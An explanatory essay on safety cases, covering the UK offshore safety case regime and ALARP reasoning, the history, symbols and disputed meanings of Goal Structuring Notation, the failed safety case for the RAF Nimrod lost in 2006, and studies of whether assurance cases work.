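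HSE treats low risks as broadly acceptable, high risks as unacceptable, and risks in between as acceptable only if they are ALARP. The example platform's risk falls in between, so the operator must show that it is ALARP as well as within the limit. The operator must also consider workers whose risk is above the average. A technician who spends most shifts beside the compressor might face a risk of 9 in 10,000, and HSE expects a more rigorous demonstration the closer the risk is to the limit.

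The operator then looks for further measures, such as a second isolation valve that would cut the chance of failure from 4 in 100 to 1 in 100. Expected deaths would fall from 0.01 to 0.0025 a year, saving 0.15 of a life over a remaining working life of 20 years. HSE values a life at £1 million in its principles, so the benefit is worth £150,000. To allow for the "gross disproportion" test, offshore companies typically multiply the value of a life by six, which HSE regards as the minimum. This raises the threshold to £900,000, so a valve costing £600,000 is reasonably practicable and the operator should fit it.

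A valve costing £2 million would fail this test, but if leaks were three times as frequent as estimated, the threshold would rise to £2.7 million and the valve would pass. HSE wants operators to take such uncertainty into account. It also expects a detailed explanation from any operator that uses numerical risk assessment to reject a measure that good practice or engineering judgement supports.

The safety case must also cover people's actions. HSE expects the description of the management system to include permits to work, the written authorisations that control maintenance. After Piper Alpha, an inspector has good reason to ask how the night shift will know that the day shift has removed a valve.

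The operator must then show what happens if the fire starts anyway. Platforms have a *temporary refuge*, where people gather while managers assess the emergency and prepare to evacuate if necessary. If reaching the refuge, accounting for everyone and launching the lifeboats takes 60 minutes, the refuge has to keep out smoke and heat for longer than that. The time estimate should allow for people who stop to help injured colleagues. The operator also has to consider the effects of a late shutdown or a ventilation failure.

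The isolation valves go on the list of critical equipment, and the verifier examines them throughout the platform's life. If the operator later wants to install a larger compressor, it may have to recalculate the risks and get a revised case accepted before the change takes effect.

### The regulator and the workforce

The regulations depend on people who can judge safety cases. Hopkins lists a competent and independent regulator among the five features of a safety case regime, and thinks many governments have made a serious error by assuming that legislation is enough. Assessing a case takes great expertise, and without it acceptance becomes a formality. Regulators must also be able to talk as equals to a company's risk managers, which means paying them much more than inspectors have traditionally earned.

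Barrell reports that the Offshore Safety Division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, 108 of them inspectors, with a target of about 400 by 1994. The government planned to increase the division's budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

HSE used its assessments to plan the inspections of each installation that followed acceptance, with topics such as the testing of emergency arrangements. Hopkins contrasts regular auditing by the regulator with remarks attributed to the director of the American offshore regulator that his agency would carry out very few audits of companies' new safety management systems, so that companies would manage themselves.

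Hopkins uses a dispute after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery to illustrate the value of a general duty such as ALARP. American regulators proposed fines of $87 million in 2009, partly because existing pressure relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that most American refineries did not apply it to existing valves. Hopkins argues that under a duty like Britain's, a court would ask whether the company had done everything reasonably practicable, and the standard's status as a recommended practice would not help the company.

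Workforce involvement is harder to judge. A separate Act in 1992 protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job, and the 2005 regulations made operators consult the representatives when preparing, reviewing or revising a case. In an earlier survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's interim evaluation, nearly a quarter thought safety cases were instructions from HSE to companies. Among safety representatives, 19 per cent seemed unaware that management had a duty to consult them. Even so, 72 per cent of workers said the requirement for an accepted case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. The survey measured opinions only two years into the regime, and most workers had taken no part in preparing a case.

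Length may be one obstacle. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy, describe cases of more than 800 pages that serve few people besides the regulator's specialists. They suggest a shorter "light" version for the workforce.

### No required notation

Neither the regulations nor HSE's assessment principles require an argument notation. The provisions of the 2015 regulations on what a case must demonstrate, and on submission, acceptance, revision and verification, do not mention GSN, CAE or any similar method, and neither do the 36 assessment principles. The headings of the 1992 schedules call for diagrams, but these are scale drawings of the installation and plans of its location.

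The date partly explains why the 1992 regulations left out both notations. Adelard's manual was still six years away, and GSN was at most in its early stages. Both notations were well established by 2005, but lawmakers and the regulator still left them out that year and in 2015.

Under its principles, HSE expects the case to present "the main arguments clearly and succinctly", with enough detail to make them convincing, and to explain the choice of methods for assessing risk. Brighton (1995), a paper on HSE's assessments, reports that the separate steps of the risk assessment should form a complete and logically consistent whole. About 45 per cent of the issue notes in HSE's sample led the duty holder to clarify its demonstration. An operator could meet these expectations with a GSN diagram or in prose. For the gas release, the case would be deficient in either form if the operator had left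 out a reasonably practicable second valve.

Hopkins recommends the *bowtie* diagram to inspectors. It places a dangerous event, such as the gas release, in the middle, with possible causes on the left, consequences on the right, and controls along the lines between them. An inspector can take it onto the platform and check whether each control is in place. A bowtie shows how an accident could happen and what should stop it, while GSN and CAE show why a reader should believe a claim about safety.

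## Goal Structuring Notation in defence and software assurance

GSN began as a remedy for safety cases that were hard to read. In a 1995 paper based on their experience of the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries, Wilson and colleagues wrote that safety engineers usually reached sound conclusions and that poor presentation mainly cost money.

### Why the arguments were hard to find

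A typical safety case was one long document that summarised and linked many others. Keeping the links consistent was difficult, and Wilson and colleagues had seen "surprising inconsistencies" between the analyses in real cases. Authors often left out the formulas and assumptions behind a calculation, so if the data changed, someone had to work out how the original analyst had reached the number. The case tended to depend on a few key people, and much of what they knew about the reasons for the design was never written down.

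Tim Kelly, one of the paper's three authors, later gave examples in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003). He describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. He also quotes a paragraph from a real industrial case that, in two sentences, refers the reader to sections of two other documents and is still unclear. Kelly gives an example of clear prose too, and accepts that well-structured text can work. But he says that not all safety engineers write well, and that with free text it is hard to be sure everyone involved has understood the argument the same way.

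Kelly adds that a company can have a document called the Safety Case, with all the usual headings, and still have no safety case if the document contains no compelling argument. Kelly uses the term for the reasoning, whereas under the offshore regulations the safety case is the document that the duty holder submits.

### From a York project to a community standard

GSN came out of two publicly funded projects at the University of York, ASAM (short for "A Safety Argument Manager") and ASAM-II. Much of this history comes from the university's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a statement written for a national assessment of British research, in which York had an interest in showing that its work had succeeded. According to the statement, the first project tried to apply Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety cases, but companies found that they needed to present their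 reasoning at several levels of detail. The researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering technique for breaking a system's goals into smaller ones. Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register were among the companies that tried the results.

John McDermid of York published an early account in 1994. *No More Spineless Safety Cases*, a 1995 paper by the group for a conference on control systems in nuclear plants, presents the argument as the spine of the case, to which engineers attach the models and evidence.

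The worked example in Wilson and colleagues' paper is an experimental computer-aided braking system for cars. The computer ran three braking programs, one basic and two more advanced, and used the most sophisticated result available. The analysts considered six ways each of the design's 11 data flows could go wrong, such as arriving late or not at all, for a total of 66 cases. They then traced how the brakes could respond out of proportion to the driver's demand. A wrong value from either advanced program was enough to cause this, but a wrong value from the basic program mattered only if both advanced programs had failed to deliver a value. The researchers therefore added goals to the diagram that the advanced programs should produce nothing when they fail and that the basic program should meet a high standard of integrity. The diagram linked these goals to the analysis that prompted them.

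In 1995 a GSN goal was a requirement the system had to meet, usually with an "owner" such as the customer or the regulator. In today's standard a goal is a claim, and the core notation has no symbol for an owner.

Companies used the early notation inconsistently because nobody had fully defined it. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis gave a fuller definition and a six-step method for building an argument. The writer states a goal and the basis on which it is stated, chooses a strategy and states the basis for that strategy, then works out the strategy in detail. The writer repeats these steps for each new subgoal and finally points to the evidence.

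Between 2007 and 2011, users from industry and universities agreed on a common standard, and they published it in November 2011. A volunteer group in the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains it. Version 2, published in January 2018, made clarifications and minor corrections, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) made larger changes. The contributors include the Ministry of Defence and Adelard. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation*, a page about its software, lists version 3 as the latest.

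### What the Ministry of Defence asked for

The Ministry of Defence's standards bind its equipment suppliers through their contracts. Defence Standard 00-55 covered safety-critical software. An interim version existed before 1997, and Wilson and colleagues used compliance with it as an example of a goal. The 1997 version was the first standard to require a safety case specifically for software. The supplier had to present "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence" that the software did or would satisfy its safety requirements.

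A companion standard, 00-56, covers safety management for defence systems as a whole. Issue 4, of June 2007, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. Issue 3, of December 2004, uses almost the same wording.

Engineering research now usually defines a safety case as 00-56 does, as a structured argument. An older definition in the Ministry's handbook on ship safety, which Kelly quotes, describes it as "a comprehensive and structured set of safety documentation".

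The 00-56 definition does not mention a notation, so a supplier can meet it in prose. It also does not mention a duty holder or a regulator. Rushby points out that standards may call for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case but offer little guidance on how to judge one. The Ministry of Defence could decline to accept equipment with a poor safety case, but only as a customer under a contract, not as a regulator.

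### The symbols

Each box in a GSN diagram has an identifier, such as G1, and a short piece of text. The box's shape shows what kind of element it is.

| Element | Symbol | What the writer puts in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How a goal follows from the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
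| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information or a definition needed to interpret a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a goal or for the choice of strategy |
| Undeveloped element | Hollow diamond beneath a goal or strategy | Nothing; it marks a line of argument that the writer has not yet developed |

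GSN has two kinds of link. A *SupportedBy* link, drawn with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to a strategy, a subgoal or a solution, or from a strategy to a subgoal. An *InContextOf* link, drawn with a hollow arrowhead, connects a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows lead away from the claim, so a reader starts at the top and follows them down to the evidence. Loops are not allowed, because a goal in a loop would support itself.

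Under the standard, a context or assumption attached to a goal also applies to the whole argument supporting that goal, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. SCSC points out that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

### The gas release as a GSN argument

Suppose the operator of the illustrative offshore platform has fitted the second isolation valve and has also considered an automatic pressure-release system, which would cost £500,000 and remove three-quarters of the remaining risk from the gas leak. Holloway showed that a GSN diagram can also be written as an indented outline, and the argument below takes a similar form.

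- **G1 (goal):** The risk to people on board from a large gas leak at the compressor is acceptable.
  - *In context of* **C1 (context):** "Acceptable" means as low as reasonably practicable, with no worker's total risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year.
  - *In context of* **C2 (context):** The platform has 100 people on board and 20 years of working life left.
  - *In context of* **A1 (assumption):** Large leaks happen no more than once in 20 years.
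  - *Supported by* **S1 (strategy):** Argue over the risk limit and then over the measures against the leak.
    - *In context of* **J1 (justification):** HSE's assessment principles call for both.
    - *Supported by* **G2 (goal):** No worker's total risk of death exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year.
      - *Supported by* **Sn1 (solution):** Risk assessment from before the second valve, giving 4.5 in 10,000 for the average worker and 9 in 10,000 for the compressor technician.
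    - *Supported by* **G3 (goal):** Isolation fails no more than once in 100 leaks.
      - *Supported by* **Sn2 (solution):** Test records for both valves.
    - *Supported by* **G4 (goal):** The temporary refuge keeps out smoke and heat for longer than the 60 minutes that evacuation takes.
      - *Supported by* **Sn3 (solution):** Smoke and heat study.
    - *Supported by* **G5 (goal, undeveloped):** Anyone who restarts equipment knows which valves are missing.
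    - *Supported by* **G6 (goal):** No other reasonably practicable measure remains.
      - *Supported by* **Sn4 (solution):** Cost comparison for the pressure-release system.

The outline makes it easier to see what depends on the leak frequency. In a safety case of several hundred pages, that estimate might be in one appendix and the cost comparison in another. Here A1 is attached to the top goal, so a reviewer who doubts A1 has to check everything beneath that goal.

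If leaks are three times as frequent as estimated, the risk limit in G2 still holds, because the second valve made failed isolations four times rarer, which more than makes up for the extra leaks. But G6 fails. On the original estimate, the remaining risk is 0.05 deaths over 20 years, and the cost test already used for the valve justifies spending up to £225,000 to remove three-quarters of it. The operator can therefore reject the £500,000 system. With three times the leaks, the test justifies spending up to £675,000, so the operator should install the system.

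The diamond on G5 shows that the operator also offers no evidence that staff will know when a valve is missing. The night staff on Piper Alpha did not know. A prose safety case could cover this gap with a few pages describing the permit-to-work system, without any evidence that people follow it.

G6 is also too broad, because it covers every possible measure but the only evidence concerns one. SCSC's guidance lists "leaps of faith" among the common errors in GSN arguments, and this is an obvious example.

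Other weaknesses would be as hard to find as in prose. The circles only refer to documents, so somebody has to read the smoke study to judge its quality. If the operator never considered that the refuge's ventilation might fail, the diagram would have no box for it and would look complete.

The outline also leaves out the law. It does not identify the operator as the duty holder or include the operator's duties to wait for acceptance, follow the accepted procedures and have a verifier examine the valves. HSE appears only in J1, as the publisher of some principles, and the argument does not show its power to refuse the case. The operator could add a goal claiming that it complies with the regulations, but this would be another claim for someone to check.

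### Argument patterns

Some safety arguments recur, especially within one industry. In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid proposed writing down the successful ones so that engineers could reuse them. The idea came from software design, where programmers keep catalogues of standard solutions to common problems. York extended GSN in 1997 to support patterns.

A pattern is a GSN argument with blanks to fill in. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) includes an example whose top goal is that software Y is acceptably safe to operate within system Z. The argument then covers each hazard the software might contribute to and each way it might do so. An engineer can fill in the blanks from a table. For an aircraft engine, Y is the fuel control software, and one hazard is fuel starvation. The software could contribute to this through its control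 of fuel distribution, the fuel pump or the cut-off valve, so the finished diagram has a separate goal for each of the three.

Patterns save work and may remind engineers of steps they would otherwise forget. Rushby thinks reusable outlines "have the utmost value" because these arguments are hard to write and review, but he also thinks it is difficult to state all the conditions under which a large pattern is valid. CAE's building blocks each cover a single step, so their conditions are easier to state. For GSN patterns, researchers have instead suggested "critical questions" for engineers to consider before using one.

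In the gas leak example, the operator might turn its compressor argument into a pattern and reuse it for all equipment that could leak gas. Isolating a compressor leaves only a small amount of gas to escape, but the closed section of a long, high-pressure pipeline could still hold enough to feed a fire for hours. The goal "isolation fails no more than once in 100 leaks" could be true of both, but meeting it would do much less to protect people on the platform from a pipeline fire. An engineer who filled in the pattern's blanks without asking how much gas the valves would trap would produce a neat but misleading argument.

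### Disputed meanings

Rushby's main criticism of GSN is that some parts of the notation have no precise meaning. In 1995 the York researchers described goal structures as having "an underlying logical interpretation", so it is reasonable to ask what that interpretation is.

A context element in Goal Structuring Notation can be ambiguous. In one of the standard's examples, the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and a context box reads "Control System Definition". Patrick Graydon of NASA noted that the box could be read as a claim that the system in use matches the definition, as extra information, or as an explanation of what "control system" means. He recommended using context only to explain terms. Rushby agrees, and adds that software could then show the explanation when a reader clicks on the term, so the diagram would not need context boxes.

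The same problem affects C2 in the gas leak example. Suppose the operator brings in 40 extra workers for a maintenance campaign. If C2 is a claim that the platform has 100 people on board, the claim is now false and the argument fails. If C2 describes the platform that the argument is about, the argument may still be sound but no longer applies to the platform as it now is. The operator has to review the case either way, but a manager who takes C2 as background information might do nothing.

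Rushby also objects that GSN lets writers connect a goal to its subgoals without a strategy, or give a strategy without justifying it. Readers then have to supply the missing reasoning, and may do so differently. In the gas leak example, nothing explains why the test records in Sn2 support G3. One reader may assume that the tests took place under the pressures of a real leak, and another that the engineers only checked that the valves closed.

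Version 3 of the standard addresses some of these criticisms. Several SupportedBy links beneath a goal now explicitly count as a single inference, so all the subgoals are needed together, and if they are true, they must be enough to establish the goal. This settles the meaning, but the definition is hard for safety arguments to meet because their evidence is almost never complete. SCSC also admitted that users had confused two of the pattern symbols, and it more clearly defined the one for choosing between alternative lines of support.

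SCSC did not adopt Graydon's single reading of context. Under version 3, a context can refer to a document or explain a term, and it also "makes an assertion in the argument structure". The supporting argument must not contradict that assertion. Readers now know how far a context extends, but C2 could still be a description or a claim. Strategies and justifications also remain optional. Rushby made this point about the first version by quoting two sentences, which say that documenting a reasoning step "can be useful" and that authors "may feel the need" to justify one. Both sentences are still in version 3.

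SCSC went against Rushby's advice on one question. Some researchers had proposed separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument for having confidence in that safety argument. They warned that writers would otherwise include everything "just in case". They suggested marking points on the diagram's links where a separate confidence argument applies. Rushby agreed with the separation but thought such points made sense only where evidence supports a goal. Version 3 allows them on any link, as well as on solutions, contexts, assumptions and justifications.

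Version 3 also introduced a way to record objections, which SCSC connected with criticism that safety cases are biased towards their conclusions. A dashed arrow shows that a goal or a piece of evidence challenges another part of the argument, and a cross marks any part that the challenge defeats. In the gas leak example, a reviewer could challenge A1 with records of more frequent leaks on similar platforms, and A1 would get a cross if the operator could not answer.

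Other documents define GSN for use by software. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification Version 2.2* (2021) describes GSN's elements and their relationships as data. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* explains how to translate GSN arguments into an international format for assurance cases so that they can move between tools. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) turns version 3 of GSN into a formal vocabulary that computers can search and process. This work makes diagrams easier to store, exchange and check for errors of form, but it cannot ensure that the writer and the reviewer of "Control System Definition" understand it the same way.

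How much this matters depends on the diagram's purpose. SCSC regards better understanding among developers, assessors and regulators as the main benefit of GSN, and a diagram can help a meeting even if some of its boxes are vague, because people can ask what they mean. Rushby is thinking of large arguments that several teams write in separate parts. If one team relies on a claim that another established under different assumptions, the two may never meet and discover the mistake. He therefore ranks graphical presentation below precise meaning. His criticism seems strongest for aircraft and weapons software, where GSN has been most popular, because many companies contribute to each system.

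### Where GSN entered regulated practice

Much of GSN's early use was in defence and air traffic control. Kelly's 2003 list of applications includes the Eurofighter's avionics, submarine propulsion, military air traffic management, Swedish air traffic control, and an extension of the London Underground. According to the University of York, Adelard later reported that 75 per cent of British military aircraft had a safety case based on GSN. This figure measures use of the notation, not its effect on safety. York also claims that the public benefits from safer systems, but gives no accident figures.

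Air traffic management is the clearest example of GSN becoming an official requirement. York reports that the 2006 safety case manual of Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, requires a documented GSN argument in every safety case report. The manual governs the form of the argument, but the power to approve or refuse a change to air traffic services comes from aviation law.

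Rushby reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers of drug infusion pumps to provide a safety case before they can sell a new model. According to York, the agency's 2010 guidance on these pumps cites Kelly's thesis, the research behind GSN. This is probably the closest the American system comes to combining safety case regulation with safety argument notation, although it covers only one type of product.

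References to GSN in other industries are weaker. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, requires a safety case and mentions GSN as a suitable technique. A 2013 handbook for the rail industry describes GSN as useful. The 2011 guidelines for civil aircraft software allow, but don't require, developers to use an assurance case to justify an alternative method.

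The volunteer working group that maintains GSN does not insist on its use either. Its *Assurance Case Guidance* (SCSC, 2021) states that there is no universally agreed structure, format or notation for an assurance case, and leaves it to each industry's standards to impose one.

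## The RAF Nimrod safety case and the evidence on argument notations

The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the RAF's Tornado combat aircraft sets out the high-level argument for peacetime flying as a GSN network (MoD, 2004). In 2006 the RAF lost a Nimrod, whose safety case the ministry had signed off. The official review of the loss describes in detail how that safety case was produced, and writers have used the review both to defend safety cases and to criticise them.

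### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire risk

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, gives the most likely cause of the loss as fuel overflowing during refuelling and igniting on a hot-air duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. The manufacturers had created this danger through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The pipes could reach 400 degrees, and the bay had no fire suppression system.

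Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod safety case had already begun in April 2001. It continued until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry group that managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

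BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct. Many of the hazards left in this state carried only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were.

QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the project team also signed it off without reading them carefully. The team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the officer in charge of the task had delegated it to a civilian safety manager who lacked the experience to run it.

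In November 2004, before the project team finished its work, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the ministry had outsourced the case entirely to the manufacturer. That simplifies his own findings, because the ministry's staff misjudged H73 themselves. He also said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to draw up the case, and that very few people there knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to see all of it had to use one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

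Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the case as paperwork. He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites that conclusion to support the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. The support is limited, because a competent engineer looking for places where fuel could meet hot pipes would probably have found the danger in any kind of safety study. The review shows that this safety case was a missed opportunity, but one failure cannot show that safety cases find more hazards than other methods.

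### The review's criticism of GSN

In his summary of what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case, Haddon-Cave blames unfinished analysis, poor management, approval of the case without reading it, and the assumption that the aircraft was safe. He does not mention GSN or any other notation.

He does criticise GSN in a separate list of 12 shortcomings of military safety cases. One is that outside consultants with little practical knowledge of an aircraft charged large sums for masses of paperwork, including outsized GSN charts. ONR, which reprinted the list for its nuclear inspectors, noted that the word "bumpf" in the same passage came from a BAE Systems employee working on the Nimrod case. The Nimrod paperwork may therefore have included such charts, but the complaint covers military safety cases generally, and it would be wrong to cite the accident as a failure of GSN.

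The list draws partly on the work of Tim Kelly of York, one of GSN's developers. In January 2008, before the review appeared, he published a short article called "Are Safety Cases Working?", which describes seven traps. One is the "illusion of pictures", in which a large coloured diagram gives its makers and viewers too much confidence. Haddon-Cave endorsed the article and added that some GSN diagrams covered an entire wall, and that the notation seemed to have become an end in itself. Kelly's warning is more credible than the same complaint from a rival would be, because he helped develop GSN.

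Another of Kelly's traps resembles what happened on the Nimrod. A writer draws the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and supports it with a reference to the hazard log, the running list of hazards and their status. If someone had done this for the Nimrod, the diagram would have shown a rectangle above a circle and looked complete, while 40 per cent of the hazards in the log were open.

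A more detailed diagram might have helped. With a separate goal for each hazard, H73 would have needed either evidence or the diamond that marks an undeveloped argument, and many diamonds would have been hard to overlook. But BAE Systems would have drawn the diagram, and it was prepared to let its customer believe the work was finished. The diagram would also have helped only if QinetiQ had looked at it.

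In his speech Haddon-Cave warned that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the writer starts from the conclusion that the equipment is safe, and that it can become too complex. He confused GSN with fault-tree analysis, a technique for working out how failures combine to cause an accident, but his first warning still applies to GSN. He had consulted Kelly and John McDermid of York, who advised that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and point out where they are not. He therefore recommended calling the documents "Risk Cases".

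He did not recommend abandoning them. He told the engineers in 2017 that safety cases were "invaluable" when people used them properly.

### One ministry in several roles

The Nimrod had a safety case in both senses, as a legal requirement and as a body of argument and evidence, but it had no outside regulator. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft and the RAF flew them. A project team within the ministry commissioned, supervised and approved the safety case, and wrote part of it. QinetiQ's independence was also limited, because it worked for the project team.

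The ministry was also under pressure to cut spending. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, lists a 3 per cent budget cut over 2000 to 2003, an assumed efficiency saving of 3 per cent every year to 2004, and a target for the logistics organisation to cut output costs by 20 per cent. Haddon-Cave found that these pressures and repeated reorganisation had distracted people from airworthiness. A project team that reported an intolerable fire risk would have been asking the organisation that had set the savings target to provide money or ground aircraft.

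The offshore regime made this kind of approval harder because HSE assessors, who were independent of the operator, had to accept its safety case first. An equally independent assessor would probably have asked why so many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open. The assessor would have needed to read the hazard log and be able to withhold consent, but would not have needed a diagram.

But outside regulation does not guarantee good safety cases. Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Witnesses described railway safety cases written by outside consultants, and audits that followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. One former railway inspector said auditors checked whether companies complied with an accepted case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

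ONR reported similar problems in the nuclear industry. Some safety cases reflected a "good news culture" that played down difficulties, or deferred problems to an action plan with uncertain dates. Others made an unsupported assumption, such as that two safety systems were far enough apart to survive the same fire, and treated it as fact in later sections. ONR found these faults because its inspectors examine the documents, the advantage its regime had over the ministry's.

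After the review, the military system gained an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains that the Authority regulates all aircraft on the military register under a charter from the Defence Secretary. It is therefore separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft but answers to the same minister. The Authority requires those accountable for the risk to life to use a safety case to show how they manage that risk. It kept the term "safety case" instead of adopting "Risk Case".

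In its audits, the new regulator found that people still poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when new aircraft were entering service. Too often, the case was "simply a repository for the Safety evidence", with nothing to connect the evidence to a claim. The Authority commissioned a study, which in 2016 recommended defining safety cases more clearly as arguments. The manual now includes a worked example in the claim, argument and evidence style, with a diagram whose caption warns readers not to use it as a template.

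In this case, regulation and structured argument support each other. The regulator found that the files contained no argument and asked for one. Its experience is a reason to think that structured arguments meet a real need, though the manual does not show that aircraft became safer as a result.

### What people who use safety cases report

*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, which Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill published for NASA in 2017, is the fullest attempt to collect evidence on the question. They reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases. Habli and colleagues, who list the claims, point out that the literature contained very little systematic empirical work and that the interviews recorded people's reports of their own experience.

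Several of the claims depend on things that no notation supplies.

| Claim for assurance cases | What a test would have to deal with |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Someone must define "suitable" before seeing the results, or the claim cannot fail |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | The assurance case is extra work, so any gain might come from the added effort |
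| They allocate responsibility better | Laws and contracts also decide who is responsible |
| They organise information better | This is the claim closest to what a notation does |
| They meet modern certification challenges | The result depends on what the certifier will accept |
| They are an efficient route to certification | The cost depends on the certifier as well as the document |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | A court or inquiry judges diligence, and the Nimrod inquiry judged it harshly |

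Habli and colleagues consider the claims valuable as a starting point but too broad to study easily.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed a smaller group in more detail for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* They invited 39 practitioners and six academics through personal contacts and industry events, and nine agreed to take part. These included two software developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from an American certifying agency, with six to 25 years of experience. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers identified the themes, a third coded the interviews separately, and the team kept only themes on which the coding substantially agreed.

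The participants then rated each benefit and challenge from 1, not at all important, to 5, extremely important. Better communication and more rigorous thinking about safety both averaged 3.86. Help with new systems for which no regulations exist averaged 3.71, and being easy to engage with averaged 3.14. Only seven of the nine participants seem to have answered, because nine whole-number ratings cannot average 3.86, while seven ratings totalling 27 do. If so, one person changing one rating by one point would account for the difference between 3.86 and 3.71.

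The interviews are more informative than the ratings. One assessor said that a structured case helped manufacturers and certifiers to be clear about what a problem was. A safety analyst said that writing down the argument exposed assumptions and made him ask whether there was evidence for them. Both described plausible ways a notation could improve safety. However, the interviewees had agreed to discuss the method, and the researchers did not compare their work with that of engineers who used prose or checklists.

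The participants also saw drawbacks, and rated scale as the biggest challenge because large arguments are hard to navigate and understand, especially as diagrams. Some worried that letting manufacturers construct their own arguments also lets them leave things out. Five recommended combining diagrams with text and tables, and the analyst who valued the rigour used GSN only "in small amounts". This fits Haddon-Cave's complaint about wall-sized charts, and suggests that the amount of notation matters as well as the choice to use it.

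In *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction*, engineers working on a system for the Merlin helicopter explain that they chose GSN for its "perceived merits" of easy construction and clear review. These were expectations they had before using GSN on the project, not measured results. Habli and colleagues regard even published successes from big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, because the systems and the ways of reporting on them vary too much to compare.

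### From general claims to testable ones

In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (2020), NASA researcher Graydon turned Rinehart and colleagues' claims into narrower hypotheses. Each specifies a form of argument, a kind of value, who receives it, and the alternative it is compared with. For example, one hypothesis could be that a GSN diagram helps a regulator's assessor find more flaws than a prose argument does. Replacing "assessor" with "developer", or "prose argument" with "hazard log", gives a different hypothesis that might turn out differently.

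Habli and colleagues prefer this to the broad claims but see two problems. The hypotheses do not add up to an explanation of how safety cases work, and their form leaves out the type of system and its circumstances, which Habli and colleagues expect to matter a great deal. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference for the software that controls the wheel brakes on an ordinary airliner. It might reduce accidents and other safety events for software that steers an uncrewed aircraft on the ground by itself, provided that the argument is not so formal that people cannot discuss it.

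The example is based on the "McDermid Square", a model in the ministry's standard under which arguments need to be more extensive when the problem and the solution are less familiar. The Nimrod is hard to place in this model because everyone involved thought of the aircraft as familiar, which made them careless, but the danger came from how separate modifications interacted, which was much less familiar.

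A study of how and when safety cases help could examine both the notation and the regulatory regime. Habli and colleagues give one hypothetical example in which a study finds a benefit only when the writers expect a regulator to review their case rigorously.

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, drawing on real arguments, which helps reviewers look for mistakes. To show that a notation also helps, researchers would have to compare how often the fallacies occur, or how often reviewers notice them, in diagrams and in prose. Holloway's text-based alternatives to GSN would be useful in such a comparison.

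### How far the lack of trials is an excuse

Habli and colleagues judge the evidence for the value of safety cases poor overall, although all three work at York, where GSN began. They add that one could say the same of most safety activities, because effects on safety are hard to measure. Companies can rarely share their data, and few will pay to assure the same system twice for a controlled comparison. They therefore think it is more useful to ask whether and when safety cases do better than the alternatives. Some critics of safety cases favour detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry, but supporters of those standards must also provide evidence.

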